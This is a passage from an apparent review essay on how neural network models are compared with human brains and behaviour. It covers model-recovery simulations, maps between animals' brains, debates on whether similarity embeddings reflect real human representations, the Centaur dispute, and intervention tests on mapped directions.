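3. They chose one fitted network as the source, drew new random triplets, and sampled one answer to each from the source's probabilities.
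4. They set the fitted maps aside and fitted all 20 networks, including the source, to the simulated answers from scratch.
5. They compared the networks' accuracy on triplets of images that had played no part in the fitting.

Each network was the source in 30 simulations for each amount of data, for a total of 600 per amount. Guessing would identify the source correctly 5% of the time.

The recovery rate, or how often the top-scoring network was the right one, was below 20% with a few thousand triplets for fitting. It was still below 50% with 100,000 triplets, which is typical of a smaller experiment, and it levelled off below 80% even with 4.2 million, about as many as in the whole THINGS collection.

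Adding 10 more networks lowered the plateau to about 70%. Identifying the source network's type of training objective or architecture was hardly easier. In the larger set, the winning network had the same type of objective as the source in 73.7% of simulations and the same type of architecture in 70.3%, even though there were only three types of objective and two of architecture.

The errors were also systematic. The analysis repeatedly identified one network, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, as the source of data that other networks had generated. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data.

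One possible cause is that networks with more units have larger maps, which may fit any data better. Avitan and Golan tested this by reducing every network to 500 principal components, so that every map had 250,000 weights, but recovery didn't improve.

The same control makes a shortage of images a less likely explanation. All the triplets came from only about 990 images, fewer than the number of units in 17 of the 20 networks. With 500 components, there were about twice as many images as features, but the problem remained.

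### Why a network can lose on its own data

The model that generated the answers has to relearn its map from those noisy answers. It would recover the original map with unlimited data, but with limited data the new map contains errors. Another model may then fit better if its original similarities are already close to the answers, because it has less to learn.

Avitan and Golan's measurements fit this explanation. For each network, they calculated the distance between every pair of THINGS images before and after fitting the map to human choices. They defined the shift as 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, after correcting for the relation between distances that involve the same image. The table shows the two networks that best predicted people's choices, followed by three that the analysis often failed to recover.

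| Network | Accuracy on human choices, no map | Accuracy, full linear map | Shift | Effective dimensions after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 59.6% | 0.17 | 16 |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 59.3% | 0.21 | 50 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 40.9% | 52.5% | 0.55 | 218 |
| NASNet Large | 38.0% | 51.1% | 0.52 | 118 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 50.7% | 0.62 | 53 |

The last column estimates how many directions the activations vary along to a meaningful extent. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the effective dimensionality is

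(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Four components with equal variance give 4. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 100/52, or about 1.9, because one component has most of the variance.

Avitan and Golan then used regression across 11,400 comparisons to explain the source's lead (its accuracy minus a rival's). Three properties had significant effects. The lead was smaller when the map had shifted the source more, and larger when it had shifted the rival more. It was also smaller when the source had a higher effective dimensionality after mapping, perhaps because a structure spread over many directions is harder to learn from noisy choices.

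The evidence for shifts is stronger than the evidence for dimensionality. When the researchers switched to intrinsic dimensionality, another estimate of the number of directions, it had no significant effect, but both effects of the shifts remained. All these results are correlations based on 20 networks, so they don't establish what causes the errors.

The size of the shifts also makes it less clear what counts as the right model. After mapping, EfficientNet-B7's distances correlated at only 0.45 with its original ones, so the map produced much of the structure in its simulated answers. Crediting those answers to CLIP ResNet-50 misidentifies the network they came from, but it may be less wrong about which original network has the most similar geometry.

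### The trade-off with accuracy

A less flexible map changes a network's representations less. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with no map, with one weight per feature, and with maps to a few output dimensions. They found a sharp trade-off, in which more flexible maps predicted people's behavior better but made it harder to identify which model had generated the simulated data.

The first two rows of the table show this effect in a real comparison. Without a map, ViT-L/16 predicts human choices about 6 percentage points better than CLIP ResNet-50. With a full map, CLIP ResNet-50 is ahead by 0.3 points, which is not a significant difference. A researcher who chose the evaluation with the highest accuracy would lose most of the evidence of a difference between the two models.

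The exact recovery rates depend on the 20 networks and the THINGS task. Avitan and Golan also say they can't tell from these results how severe the trade-off is for brain recordings, which contain many continuous responses instead of one choice per trial. A more basic limitation is that the true model was always among the candidates. In a real experiment it almost certainly isn't, so a method that passes a recovery test may still mislead.

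They also suggest testing models on unfamiliar kinds of stimuli, or on stimuli chosen to make the models disagree, among other remedies. Some evidence from neuroscience supports this. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, models' scores for predicting neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on naturalistic images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic images unlike those used for fitting. The wider range makes the models easier to tell apart, but it doesn't prove that their ranking on the synthetic images is correct.

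A simulated brain allows a more direct test because its mechanism is known. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used an automated search, guided by a language model, to find models of a simulated zebrafish's neural activity. The search found models that predicted ordinary test data with excellent accuracy but failed on unfamiliar stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. Giving the search information about the circuit's structure was enough to recover the mechanism.

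### Maps that relate one brain to another

Thobani and colleagues argue that researchers don't have to choose between accuracy and identifying the right mechanism. They start from the fact that brains also differ from one another. If predicting one mouse's visual cortex from another's requires a certain kind of map, they argue, researchers should compare a model with a mouse using the same kind of map, not a more flexible one.

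They call this standard the inter-animal transform class, an idea they take from the philosophy of neuroscience. It is the smallest set of functions that maps responses in one subject's brain area onto responses in the same area of another subject as accurately as possible. Responses can be mapped from either mouse to the other, so a model that matches a mouse as well as another mouse does should also map well in both directions.

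A good class must align the same area across subjects while keeping different areas apart. Thobani and colleagues call this specificity and measure it with a silhouette score. For one area in one subject, let a be the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects, and b the average dissimilarity to all other areas. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Some invented numbers show why the strictest map doesn't automatically win:

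| Map | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Intermediate | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Very flexible | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The very strict map makes everything look different, including the same area in two subjects. The very flexible map makes everything look alike.

#### Undoing the activation function

Their best map for simulated subjects was the three-step one described earlier, which they call the zippering transform. The simulated networks used the softplus function, which turns a unit's input x into the output y = ln(1 + eˣ). Its inverse is x = ln(eʸ − 1).

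For example, suppose that a unit in subject B always receives an input 4 lower than the matching unit in subject A.

| Image | Input to A | Input to B | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4.02 | 0.69 |

Subtracting 4 from A's inputs gives B's inputs exactly, but no straight line relates the outputs. From image 1 to image 2, B's output rises by about 0.08 for every unit that A's output rises, and from image 2 to image 3 by about 0.30. The zippering transform converts A's output of 2.13 back into an input of 2, subtracts 4, and applies softplus to get 0.13.

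In the simulated population, this transform had higher specificity than ridge regression, soft matching, RSA or a seven-layer network. It improved on ridge regression in both accuracy and specificity.

#### Mice and people

Nobody knows the exact activation function of a real neuron, so Thobani and colleagues used an approximate version. It first reshapes the distribution of each neuron's responses to be closer to a bell curve, which partly undoes the activation function, and later applies an exponential instead of softplus.

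They tested it on electrode recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice, which had seen 118 visual stimuli 50 times each. They predicted each mouse's responses from the pooled neurons of the others. The approximate transform was more accurate than ridge regression, and soft matching had the lowest accuracy and specificity of the three. The researchers take this as a hint that an activation function shapes the relationship between real brains as well, although 118 stimuli are few for fitting such maps.

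The human data were fMRI responses in seven visual areas to 1,000 photographs. Ordinary ridge regression had the best accuracy and specificity. Stricter versions, which forced most weights to zero, did worse on both. The zippering transform was no more accurate than ridge regression, possibly because each voxel averages over so many neurons that the effect of the activation function disappears.

### Where the two studies disagree

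Thobani and colleagues describe their results as proof by example that accuracy and specificity don't inherently conflict, and they cite an earlier version of Avitan and Golan's study among the work suggesting a conflict. But Thobani and colleagues measure specificity, which is whether a method can tell one brain area or network layer from another, while Avitan and Golan measure recovery, which is whether it can tell which of 20 networks produced the data. A map could separate V1 from V4 and still fail to show which of two networks is the better model of V4.

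The studies also treat strict maps differently, which probably explains much of why Avitan and Golan found that stricter was better and Thobani and colleagues found that it could be worse. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, the network that generated the answers used the same class of map that the researchers later fitted. When they tested the networks without a map, for example, the answers also came from unmapped similarities, so strictness never put the right network at a disadvantage. Thobani and colleagues compared subjects that differed from one another, and the strictest maps couldn't remove those differences.

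Thobani and colleagues agree with Avitan and Golan that a high score under a very flexible map is poor evidence, and Avitan and Golan list maps based on differences between individuals as a possible improvement. They disagree about whether accuracy has to be traded for the ability to tell models apart. Avitan and Golan recommend giving up some accuracy to keep models distinguishable. Thobani and colleagues think a researcher who finds the right class of maps and maps in both directions shouldn't have to.

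For human brain data, the best class of maps that Thobani and colleagues found was ridge regression, which picked the wrong architecture for some layers in Han and colleagues' noiseless test. For these data, Thobani and colleagues' approach therefore mainly adds mapping in the reverse direction. Neither study tested whether mapping both ways recovers a known network from noisy data. A fair test would use copies of each network trained from different starting weights, with realistic noise and only a sample of the units.

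Applying the approach to behaviour would be even harder, because the THINGS participants made about 380 choices each on average, far too few to infer one person's coordinates for all the objects and map them onto another's.

### Differences between brains as a pass mark

Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the top model is good enough. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes an absolute standard. A model passes if its internal responses differ from individual brains no more than those brains differ from one another. A model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour.

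The researcher chooses a measure of dissimilarity, corrects it for noise, and uses it to calculate the distances between every pair of subjects and between the model and each subject. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances, and the model's distances are not systematically larger on average.

Models usually look closer to the goal when they are judged against the similarity between people's brains instead of the noise ceiling. Suppose a model's similarity to a person's brain is 0.54, the noise ceiling from that person's repeated recordings is 0.80, and the similarity between two people's brains is 0.60. The model reaches 68% of the noise ceiling but 90% of the similarity between people. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in recordings from the macaque inferotemporal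 cortex and the mouse visual cortex. Models fall well short in the monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, and in human hearing and language.

Passing the test doesn't identify the right model, because several quite different models may pass. Feather and colleagues accept this, and argue that data can only rule models out and that researchers need harder datasets when many models pass. The result also depends on the map, since a flexible map can raise both a model's similarity to the brain and the similarity between brains. Citing Thobani and colleagues, they recommend the strictest class of maps that suits the question.

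The test may also be too easy to pass with little data. With three participants, as in the fMRI part of THINGS, a symmetric measure gives three distances between people and three between the model and people. Even if all three model distances are larger than those between people, a two-sided rank test gives p = 0.1, so the difference can never be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the second condition could rule out bad models.

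Feather and colleagues reply that such problems are limitations of the dataset, and that researchers should measure how the similarity between subjects changes as they add neurons, stimuli and repetitions. But if finding no significant difference counts in a model's favour, models still have an advantage in small studies, which are less likely to detect a difference. Requiring evidence that the difference is below a stated margin would remove that advantage.

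## Whether the human latents are representations people use

Suppose researchers could always identify the model that best fits the human latents. They would still learn little about people if people don't use anything like those latents. To say that the 49 THINGS dimensions capture a human cognitive representation is to make at least five claims:

1. The latents predict what people do.
2. Their format, including the axes and the use of coordinates at all, belongs to people and not to the analyst.
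3. The same latents apply when the task changes.
4. Individuals have them, not just the average of a large group.
5. They predict behaviour because people have and use them.

The THINGS embeddings predict human judgments well, coming within about four percentage points of the noise ceiling. But Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that psychologists design experiments around conditions on which theories disagree, and a model can fit well overall while failing in those conditions. If 95 of 100 questions are easy and the other five separate two theories, a model that gets only those five wrong still scores 95%. This is a risk with random triplets, because most of them compare very different things.

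### Trading representation against process

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether the mind stores a mental image as something like a picture or as abstract statements, such as "the vertical line meets the curve at the top". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments couldn't settle the question. Behaviour depends on both a representation and the processes that operate on it, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

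He illustrated this with an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. Here are two explanations of how they do it:

- **Pictures:** The mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. It turns the grid a few degrees at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid.
- **Statements:** The mind stores a list of statements about the letter's lines, including the angle at which the letter is tilted. It changes that angle a few degrees at a time until the letter is upright, then compares the list with a stored list.

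If every step takes the same time, both explanations predict the same increase in the time people need as letters are tilted further.

Anderson showed how to construct such a rival in general. Suppose a model turns a stimulus s into an internal state E(s), changes that state with a process T and responds with a process D. Let f be a function that rewrites the internal states in another format and can be undone. The rival uses

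E* = f E, T* = f T f⁻¹, D* = D f⁻¹.

It responds to everything as the original does, because each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it:

D* T* E*(s) = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(s) = D T E(s).

Taken literally, this recipe has the mind turn the rival's statements into a grid, rotate the grid and convert it back at every step. The only net effect is a new value for the angle, which the mind could calculate directly, so the rival is no more far-fetched than the original.

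The same trade-off affects human latents. Suppose Anna represents the leaf, lizard and dog from the earlier example with Model 1's coordinates (greenness, then animacy), and Ben uses Model 2's. Each calculates the similarity of two objects as w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂, where x and y are the objects' coordinates and w₁ and w₂ are weights.

| | Leaf | Lizard | Dog | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 and 4 |
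| Ben | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

For both Anna and Ben, the similarity is 0.25 between the leaf and the lizard, 1 between the lizard and the dog, and 0 between the leaf and the dog. They would therefore make each choice with the same probability, although their coordinates differ. A researcher who assumes equal weights would infer Ben's coordinates from Anna's answers.

This goes further than the rotations that the sparsity prior has to rule out, because those leave the plain inner product unchanged. If researchers don't know how people compare two objects, any invertible matrix R can change the coordinates, as long as the comparison changes to match. If A is the matrix of weights in the comparison and A* = (R⁻¹)ᵀAR⁻¹, then

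xᵀAy = (Rx)ᵀA*(Ry).

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support his conclusions. Hayes-Roth objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible function connects the two theories' internal states. If the statements about a letter left out the exact shape of its curve, no function could rebuild the picture from them, and a task that depended on the curve could distinguish the two theories. Anderson's argument therefore applies only to formats that preserve the same distinctions.

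Anderson thought that parsimony, efficiency and brain data might narrow the choice of format, but doubted that indirect brain data would identify one. In one study he discusses, the right hemisphere had the advantage when faces were easy to tell apart and the left when they were hard to tell apart, although participants had learned the faces in the same way in both cases. The hemispheres may therefore differ in how they use stored information rather than how they store it. The same doubt applies to dimensions that predict fMRI responses.

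### How similarity depends on the question

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned whether any space is the right format for human representations. Distance is the same in both directions, but people judge an ellipse to be more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse. Two points that are both close to a third also can't be very far from each other. Yet Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, while Jamaica and Russia hardly seem similar at all.

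Tversky's alternative was to describe each object as a set of features. If object a has the features A and object b has the features B, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A only) − β f(B only),

where f measures how prominent a group of features is and θ, α and β are weights. For example, suppose that North Korea and China share features with a total prominence of 4, while North Korea has 1 of its own and China has 3. If θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.6. The similarity of China to North Korea is only 4 − 2.4 − 0.2 = 1.4, because the features of the country that comes first count for more.

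The odd-one-out choice model can represent the Caribbean example because it uses inner products instead of distances. With one dimension for "Caribbean" and one for "communist", Jamaica is (1, 0), Cuba is (1, 1) and Russia is (0, 1), so the similarity is 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 0 for Jamaica and Russia. But inner products are always symmetric, and the odd-one-out task couldn't reveal an asymmetry because participants never judge how similar one object is *to* another. A good fit on this task therefore doesn't show that people's similarities are symmetric.

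Another difficulty is that similarity depends on what someone is trying to do. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970) gives the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, while a pilot cares more about their weight and a passenger about their destination. Two suitcases can therefore be alike for one person and different for another, without either person being wrong.

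Tversky's theory allows for this, because he assumed that people know a lot about an object and extract a short list of relevant features for each task. On this view, latents inferred from a task might describe only the short list. In the odd-one-out task, the third object is also part of the context in which people compare the other two. An embedding with one fixed similarity for each pair averages over these contexts, which may partly explain why maps that depend on context do better.

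Tversky proposed that a feature carries more weight when it helps to sort the available objects into groups, but this context effect has become less certain. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Evers and Lakens in 2014, and classes its outcome as mixed. They found an average effect of 4.75%, close to Tversky's original result, but the remaining effect that they could attribute to this principle was 0.41%, which was not significant. This doesn't affect the more basic point that people use different properties for different purposes.

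The fitted maps give mixed evidence on whether latents carry over to other tasks and images. The map Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to THINGS choices helped with an image-arranging task, but Peterson and colleagues' weights didn't transfer between sets of photographs. The latents may capture fairly stable, broad differences between objects, while people's finer comparisons may depend more on the task.

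### When the average describes nobody

Researchers usually pool choices from thousands of people, which can produce a space that no individual has. Suppose half the participants compare things only by colour, the other half compare them only by whether they are animals, and everyone always chooses according to the similarities in the table.

| | Leaf–lizard | Lizard–dog | Leaf–dog |
|---|---|---|---|
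| Colour group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The colour group always picks the dog as the odd one out, and the animal group always picks the leaf. The pooled answers are split evenly between the two. The average similarities require two dimensions, with the leaf at (0.71, 0), the lizard at (0.71, 0.71) and the dog at (0, 0.71). In this space, the lizard is equally similar to the leaf and the dog. But each participant uses only one dimension and always gives the same answer.

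The pooled space would still score as well as possible, because no single answer for everyone can be right more than half the time. Asking people the same question twice would reveal the problem. If everyone had the pooled space and chose at random between two equally good answers, they would change their answer about half the time, but in the example nobody ever changes theirs.

Averaging can also increase the number of dimensions, as it does here from one to two. Some of the 66 dimensions in the THINGS embedding could therefore reflect differences among its 12,340 participants. Such differences can be large. Kawakita and colleagues found one between people with typical and atypical colour vision, which a single colour space for everyone would hide.

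### Construct validity and individual judgements

Psychologists have long had to decide whether a test measures something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the theoretical quantity it is named after. Two especially useful kinds of evidence are convergent evidence, that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence, that it agrees less with measures of different things. A vocabulary test, for example, should agree with other vocabulary tests more than with a test of reading speed.

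If human latents describe an individual's representation, coordinates inferred from that person's odd-one-out choices should also predict how they sort, remember and confuse the objects. That would be convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence would be that the coordinates predict the person's behaviour better than another person's coordinates do, and better than simple image properties such as colour and outline. Some convergent evidence already exists for groups. For example, Sanders and colleagues found that coordinates from similarity ratings of rocks also predicted how people categorised them.

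Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eight people individually in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*. Each person had viewed thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner. Each also had 45 minutes to arrange the same set of 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones close together. The researchers used a separate encoding model for each person, fitted to that person's brain responses to about 9,000 other photographs.

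The similarities between a person's recorded brain responses to the 100 photographs correlated at only 0.15 with that person's judgements. The similarities between the encoding model's predicted responses correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.20. Chong and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions contain less noise than the recordings.

To test whether the models also captured differences between people, the researchers checked whether pairs of people with more similar judgements also had more similar models, using all 28 pairs. They then repeated both tests after fine-tuning the models to match human similarity judgements in one of two ways. The general version used DreamSim, a model of image similarity trained on many people's judgements. For the personal version, they first gave each DreamSim feature a separate weight, fitted to one person's arrangement of the photographs.

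| Source of the similarities | Correlation with a person's own judgements | Match to differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Encoding model with general DreamSim | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| Encoding model with personal DreamSim | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Personal DreamSim alone | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The original encoding models provide weak convergent evidence, because they agree somewhat with each person's judgements, but they fail the discriminant test. The differences between the eight models closely followed the differences between people's brain recordings (a correlation of 0.82) but didn't correspond to differences in how those people judged similarity.

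Fine-tuning with personal DreamSim fixed this by adding information from the person's judgements. Afterwards, the differences between the models no longer significantly matched the differences between the brain recordings, and the models predicted voxel responses about 9% less accurately. The brain data may still have contributed, because the personally fine-tuned encoding models predicted judgements better than personal DreamSim did alone.

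The researchers fitted the DreamSim weights to 80 photographs and tested them on the other 20, so the weights didn't just reproduce the arrangements they were fitted to. Some of the match between people could still come from differences in how carefully they did the task. If one participant arranged the photographs carelessly, both that person's judgements and the model fitted to them might differ from everyone else's. Repeating the task would help separate careless answers from stable differences in perception.

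The results come from only eight people, so they also don't rule out that brain recordings contain information about individual judgements. Chong and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Charest and colleagues that found stable individual patterns in brain activity related to differences in perceived similarity.

### When a correlate counts as a representation

Guest and Martin argue in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?* that a correlation isn't enough to make something a representation. Their example is a brick in an outside wall, which gets warm on sunny days and damp on wet ones, so anyone who measures its temperature and moisture can learn about the weather. If correlation were enough, the brick would represent the weather.

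Their main target is the cognitive map, a map-like record of the environment that many neuroscientists associate with the hippocampus. They accept that researchers can find brain activity that mirrors the layout of a maze, but argue that this activity doesn't explain how a rat finds its way, because something would have to read the map and plan a route. An explanation that assumes an intelligent map-reader inside the rat must also explain that reader's intelligence. The title refers to the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake can't include a cake, even a small one.

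The philosopher Frances Egan, whom Guest and Martin follow here, distinguishes a theory of what a system computes from researchers' descriptions of its states. For example, "this dimension stands for metal" helps readers follow an explanation, but a theory must also specify what happens to the value on that dimension. The odd-one-out choice model does include a simple process, which turns inner products into probabilities. But researchers chose that process partly for convenience, and the Anna and Ben example shows that another process with other coordinates would fit equally well.

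Martínez describes an influential view that a representation must have a consumer, a mechanism that uses it. A theory of representation must also allow for error. For example, someone who sees a white wall under a hidden red light may represent it as red.

People's errors could help test whether they use a human latent. Suppose people mistake a silver-painted plastic spoon for metal. If they use a "metal" dimension, the spoon should have a high value on it, and that value should lead them to make other mistakes, such as expecting the spoon to feel cold. Finding both would be better evidence than a correlation between the dimension and the actual material of ordinary spoons, because people might tell those spoons apart by shine alone.

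Guest and Martin also warn against putting human cognition into a model and then presenting the model's output as an explanation of human cognition. This warning applies to AligNet's teacher. It agrees with people partly because it was fitted to their choices, so its agreement doesn't explain how people make those choices.

They conclude that no amount of correlation can justify the claim that the brain represents things in a particular way. This seems right if the correlations come from one task and researchers haven't proposed how people use the representation. But correlations can still be evidence against a proposal. If Anna's supposed "metal" dimension fails to predict any of her other judgements about metal objects, a theory that she uses it for all those judgements is probably wrong.

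### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues introduced it in *Nature* in 2025. To train it, they converted 160 experiments, ranging from memory tasks to gambling games, into text and called the collection Psych-101. It contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and each text describes a participant's whole session.

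Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small number of additional ones, according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model, Centaur, predicted behaviour better than the models psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and also did well on some experiments that differed from those in its training data. Binz and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning brought the model's internal activity closer to human brain activity.

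Centaur predicts behaviour across far more tasks than any set of human latents discussed so far. If accurate prediction across tasks were enough to show that a system represents things as people do, there would be a strong case that Centaur does.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur's success at predicting human choices isn't enough, because Centaur doesn't propose any mechanism of cognition. A good theory rules out some possible results. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember longer lists of words better than shorter ones, or memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. They argue that Centaur could learn to predict such data if they appeared in its training set. Its success therefore shows that human choices contain regularities, but not why they contain these regularities and not others.

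Orr and colleagues also note that the original language model has 70 billion parameters, or 7,000 for every choice in Psych-101. This comparison exaggerates how freely Binz and colleagues could fit the data, because they trained only a much smaller set of additional parameters. A more serious criticism from Orr and colleagues is that many participants saw pictures or had to respond at a certain pace, while Centaur was given a text description of the experiment. Nobody had given people the text versions, so researchers couldn't tell whether people would behave the same way in the task Centaur performed.

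Da Pelo and colleagues call the mistake of inferring similar processes from similar behaviour the "ascription fallacy". Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but the way a bird flaps its wings doesn't explain how an aeroplane flies. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match human choices, so a close match isn't surprising, and many different internal processes could produce it.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tested other language models on the two-step task, in which a person's first choice affects which options come next. The models were given information about the task's structure but no special training on it. Some predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and the differences were not always statistically significant. Models without such training could also match Centaur's agreement with fMRI data. This suggests that neither result depends on Centaur having acquired a human-like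 process during fine-tuning, although several of the models could still share such a process.

The claim about brain activity has the same weakness as other encoding results, because Centaur and a human participant may both have information about the task and earlier outcomes but use it differently.

The published claims for Centaur are more modest than some of the criticism suggests. As Orr and colleagues acknowledge, Binz and colleagues' 2024 preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but the *Nature* paper mentions the idea only in its conclusion and doesn't make a strong claim. It presents a model that predicts behaviour in any domain only as a step towards a unified theory. Orr and colleagues agree with this general reasoning but deny that a model without cognitive mechanisms can be such a step.

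The two sides disagree more sharply about Allen Newell's criteria for a theory of mind, which include learning from the environment and behaving well in unfamiliar situations. Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur is the first model to meet most of them. Orr and colleagues reply that the learning happened during training and that the finished model doesn't learn. Centaur can respond to earlier trials because they are in the text it receives, but its parameters don't change.

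Shah and colleagues give a reason to take Centaur's breadth seriously. A model that fits one experiment may have succeeded by chance or because of a peculiarity of the task, but these explanations are less plausible when it fits many related experiments. They still don't think a good fit is enough, and say that researchers also need to compare models that differ in known ways to find out which properties are necessary for the human-like behaviour.

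A model that predicts people's choices can help researchers find a theory of those choices even if its internal processes aren't human-like. Suppose a simple model of learning predicts 60% of people's choices in a task and Centaur predicts 75%. The difference shows that people's choices contain regularities that the simple model doesn't capture. Researchers can look at the choices that only Centaur predicts and try to work out what people are doing. Centaur's accuracy would also give them an estimate of how well a better theory could predict choices.

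### Latents that need not be literal

A similar defence of human latents is that a set of coordinates might usefully describe people's judgements even if nobody has a list of 49 numbers in their head. In the same way, a ring's centre of gravity is in the empty space in its middle, but it is still the right point for calculating how the ring will tip over.

Anderson recommended something like this approach to theories of imagery. He thought researchers should try to build a model that explains the available data, without claiming it is the only one that could. Such a model is still easy to prove wrong, and disproving it also disproves every model that makes the same predictions. At the time, no pictorial or propositional model came close to explaining all the results on imagery, so he considered this goal more worthwhile than deciding between the two kinds.

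Some idealisation is unavoidable, because a model that copied every detail of a person would be no easier to understand than the person. Da Pelo and colleagues quote Rosenblueth and Wiener's joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. They therefore treat the resemblance between a model's mechanisms and a person's as a matter of degree, and argue that researchers should judge it separately from how well the model's behaviour matches the person's.

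How much idealisation is acceptable depends on what researchers want from the latents. Pooled coordinates with arbitrary axes are enough to predict average similarity ratings. To predict how one person will judge two photographs, researchers need evidence from that person, as the results from Chong and colleagues show. To claim that a network shares the human concept of metal, they need evidence that people have and use a separate dimension for metal. Otherwise, the network may match only a convenient summary of people's choices.

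## Testing a mapped direction by intervention

A map can fit human data well by using information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a network classifies whether a photograph shows something made of metal by computing the score 3a, where unit a responds to shine. Another unit, b, responds to grey, but no later layer uses it. Most metal objects in the photographs are both grey and shiny, so a regression from the network to the human latent "made of metal" may put most of its weight on b. The map would then predict people's judgements mostly from a unit that has no effect on the network's classification.

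An intervention can reveal this. The researcher changes the activations along the mapped direction, lets the network finish, and checks whether the output changes. If h is the list of activations for one photograph and u is the mapped direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher can move the activations by a distance α,

h′ = h + αu,

or remove whatever they contain along u,

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

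In the example, moving the activations along b never changes the score, whereas moving them by 1 along a changes it by 3.

The researcher should predict the intervention's effects in advance. If the network uses a "metal" direction, raising a plastic spoon's value on that direction should make the network more likely to group the spoon with a steel fork, but shouldn't affect whether the network can tell a terrier from a spaniel. If both change, the intervention may simply have damaged the network.

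Large enough changes in any direction will affect the output, so researchers also need to move the activations the same distance in random directions. This is a weak test in a large layer, because with 4,096 units, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any direction the network uses. Stricter tests use random directions along which the activations naturally vary as much as they do along u, or directions mapped to other human latents.

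The map's weights may also be the wrong direction to move the activations in. Suppose unit 1 equals "metal" plus the brightness of the photograph, and unit 2 equals brightness alone. The map that recovers "metal" is unit 1 minus unit 2, so its weights are (1, −1). But if an object became more metallic and nothing else changed, the activations would move along (1, 0). Moving them along (1, −1) also lowers the encoded brightness, which could be what changes the output.

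### Perturbing emotional valence

Rothermel, Daftarian and colleagues (2024), in *On the cognitive alignment between humans and machines*, intervened on both sides of a map. They used fMRI data from four people who had viewed more than 9,000 images, and a very deep variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a set of numbers and can generate an image from such numbers. The model's numbers aligned with the brain responses at a correlation of about 0.4.

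The researchers then shifted either the model's representations or the fMRI data along dimensions related to emotional valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an image is). They report highly consistent effects across the model and the four people, which they interpret as a sign of universal cognitive alignment. None of the nonlinear maps they tried, with terms up to the fifth power, did better than ridge regression.

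The intervention on the human side changed recorded data, not anyone's brain, so it can't show that people use the valence dimension. A linear map may also produce some of the consistency by itself. If the map predicts brain responses as y = Bx, adding d to the model's numbers x always adds Bd to the predicted responses. If a linear formula then estimates valence from those responses, its estimate changes by the same amount for every image. To avoid this problem, new participants could rate images generated after a shift along the valence direction and images generated after equally large shifts in random directions.

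Valence also tends to correlate with simple visual properties, such as colour. *Assessing the Alignment of Popular CNNs to the Brain for Valence Appraisal* (2025) compared convolutional networks with people's behaviour and fMRI responses, and found that the networks struggled to go beyond simple visual processing when appraising valence. Those networks are not image generators, but the result is a reason to check whether moving along a "valence" direction mostly makes images brighter or more colourful.

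### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

Researchers can't usually edit a person's brain activity, but they can use a fitted map to choose stimuli that should change it. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, did this for the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas that respond selectively to language:

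1. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during fMRI.
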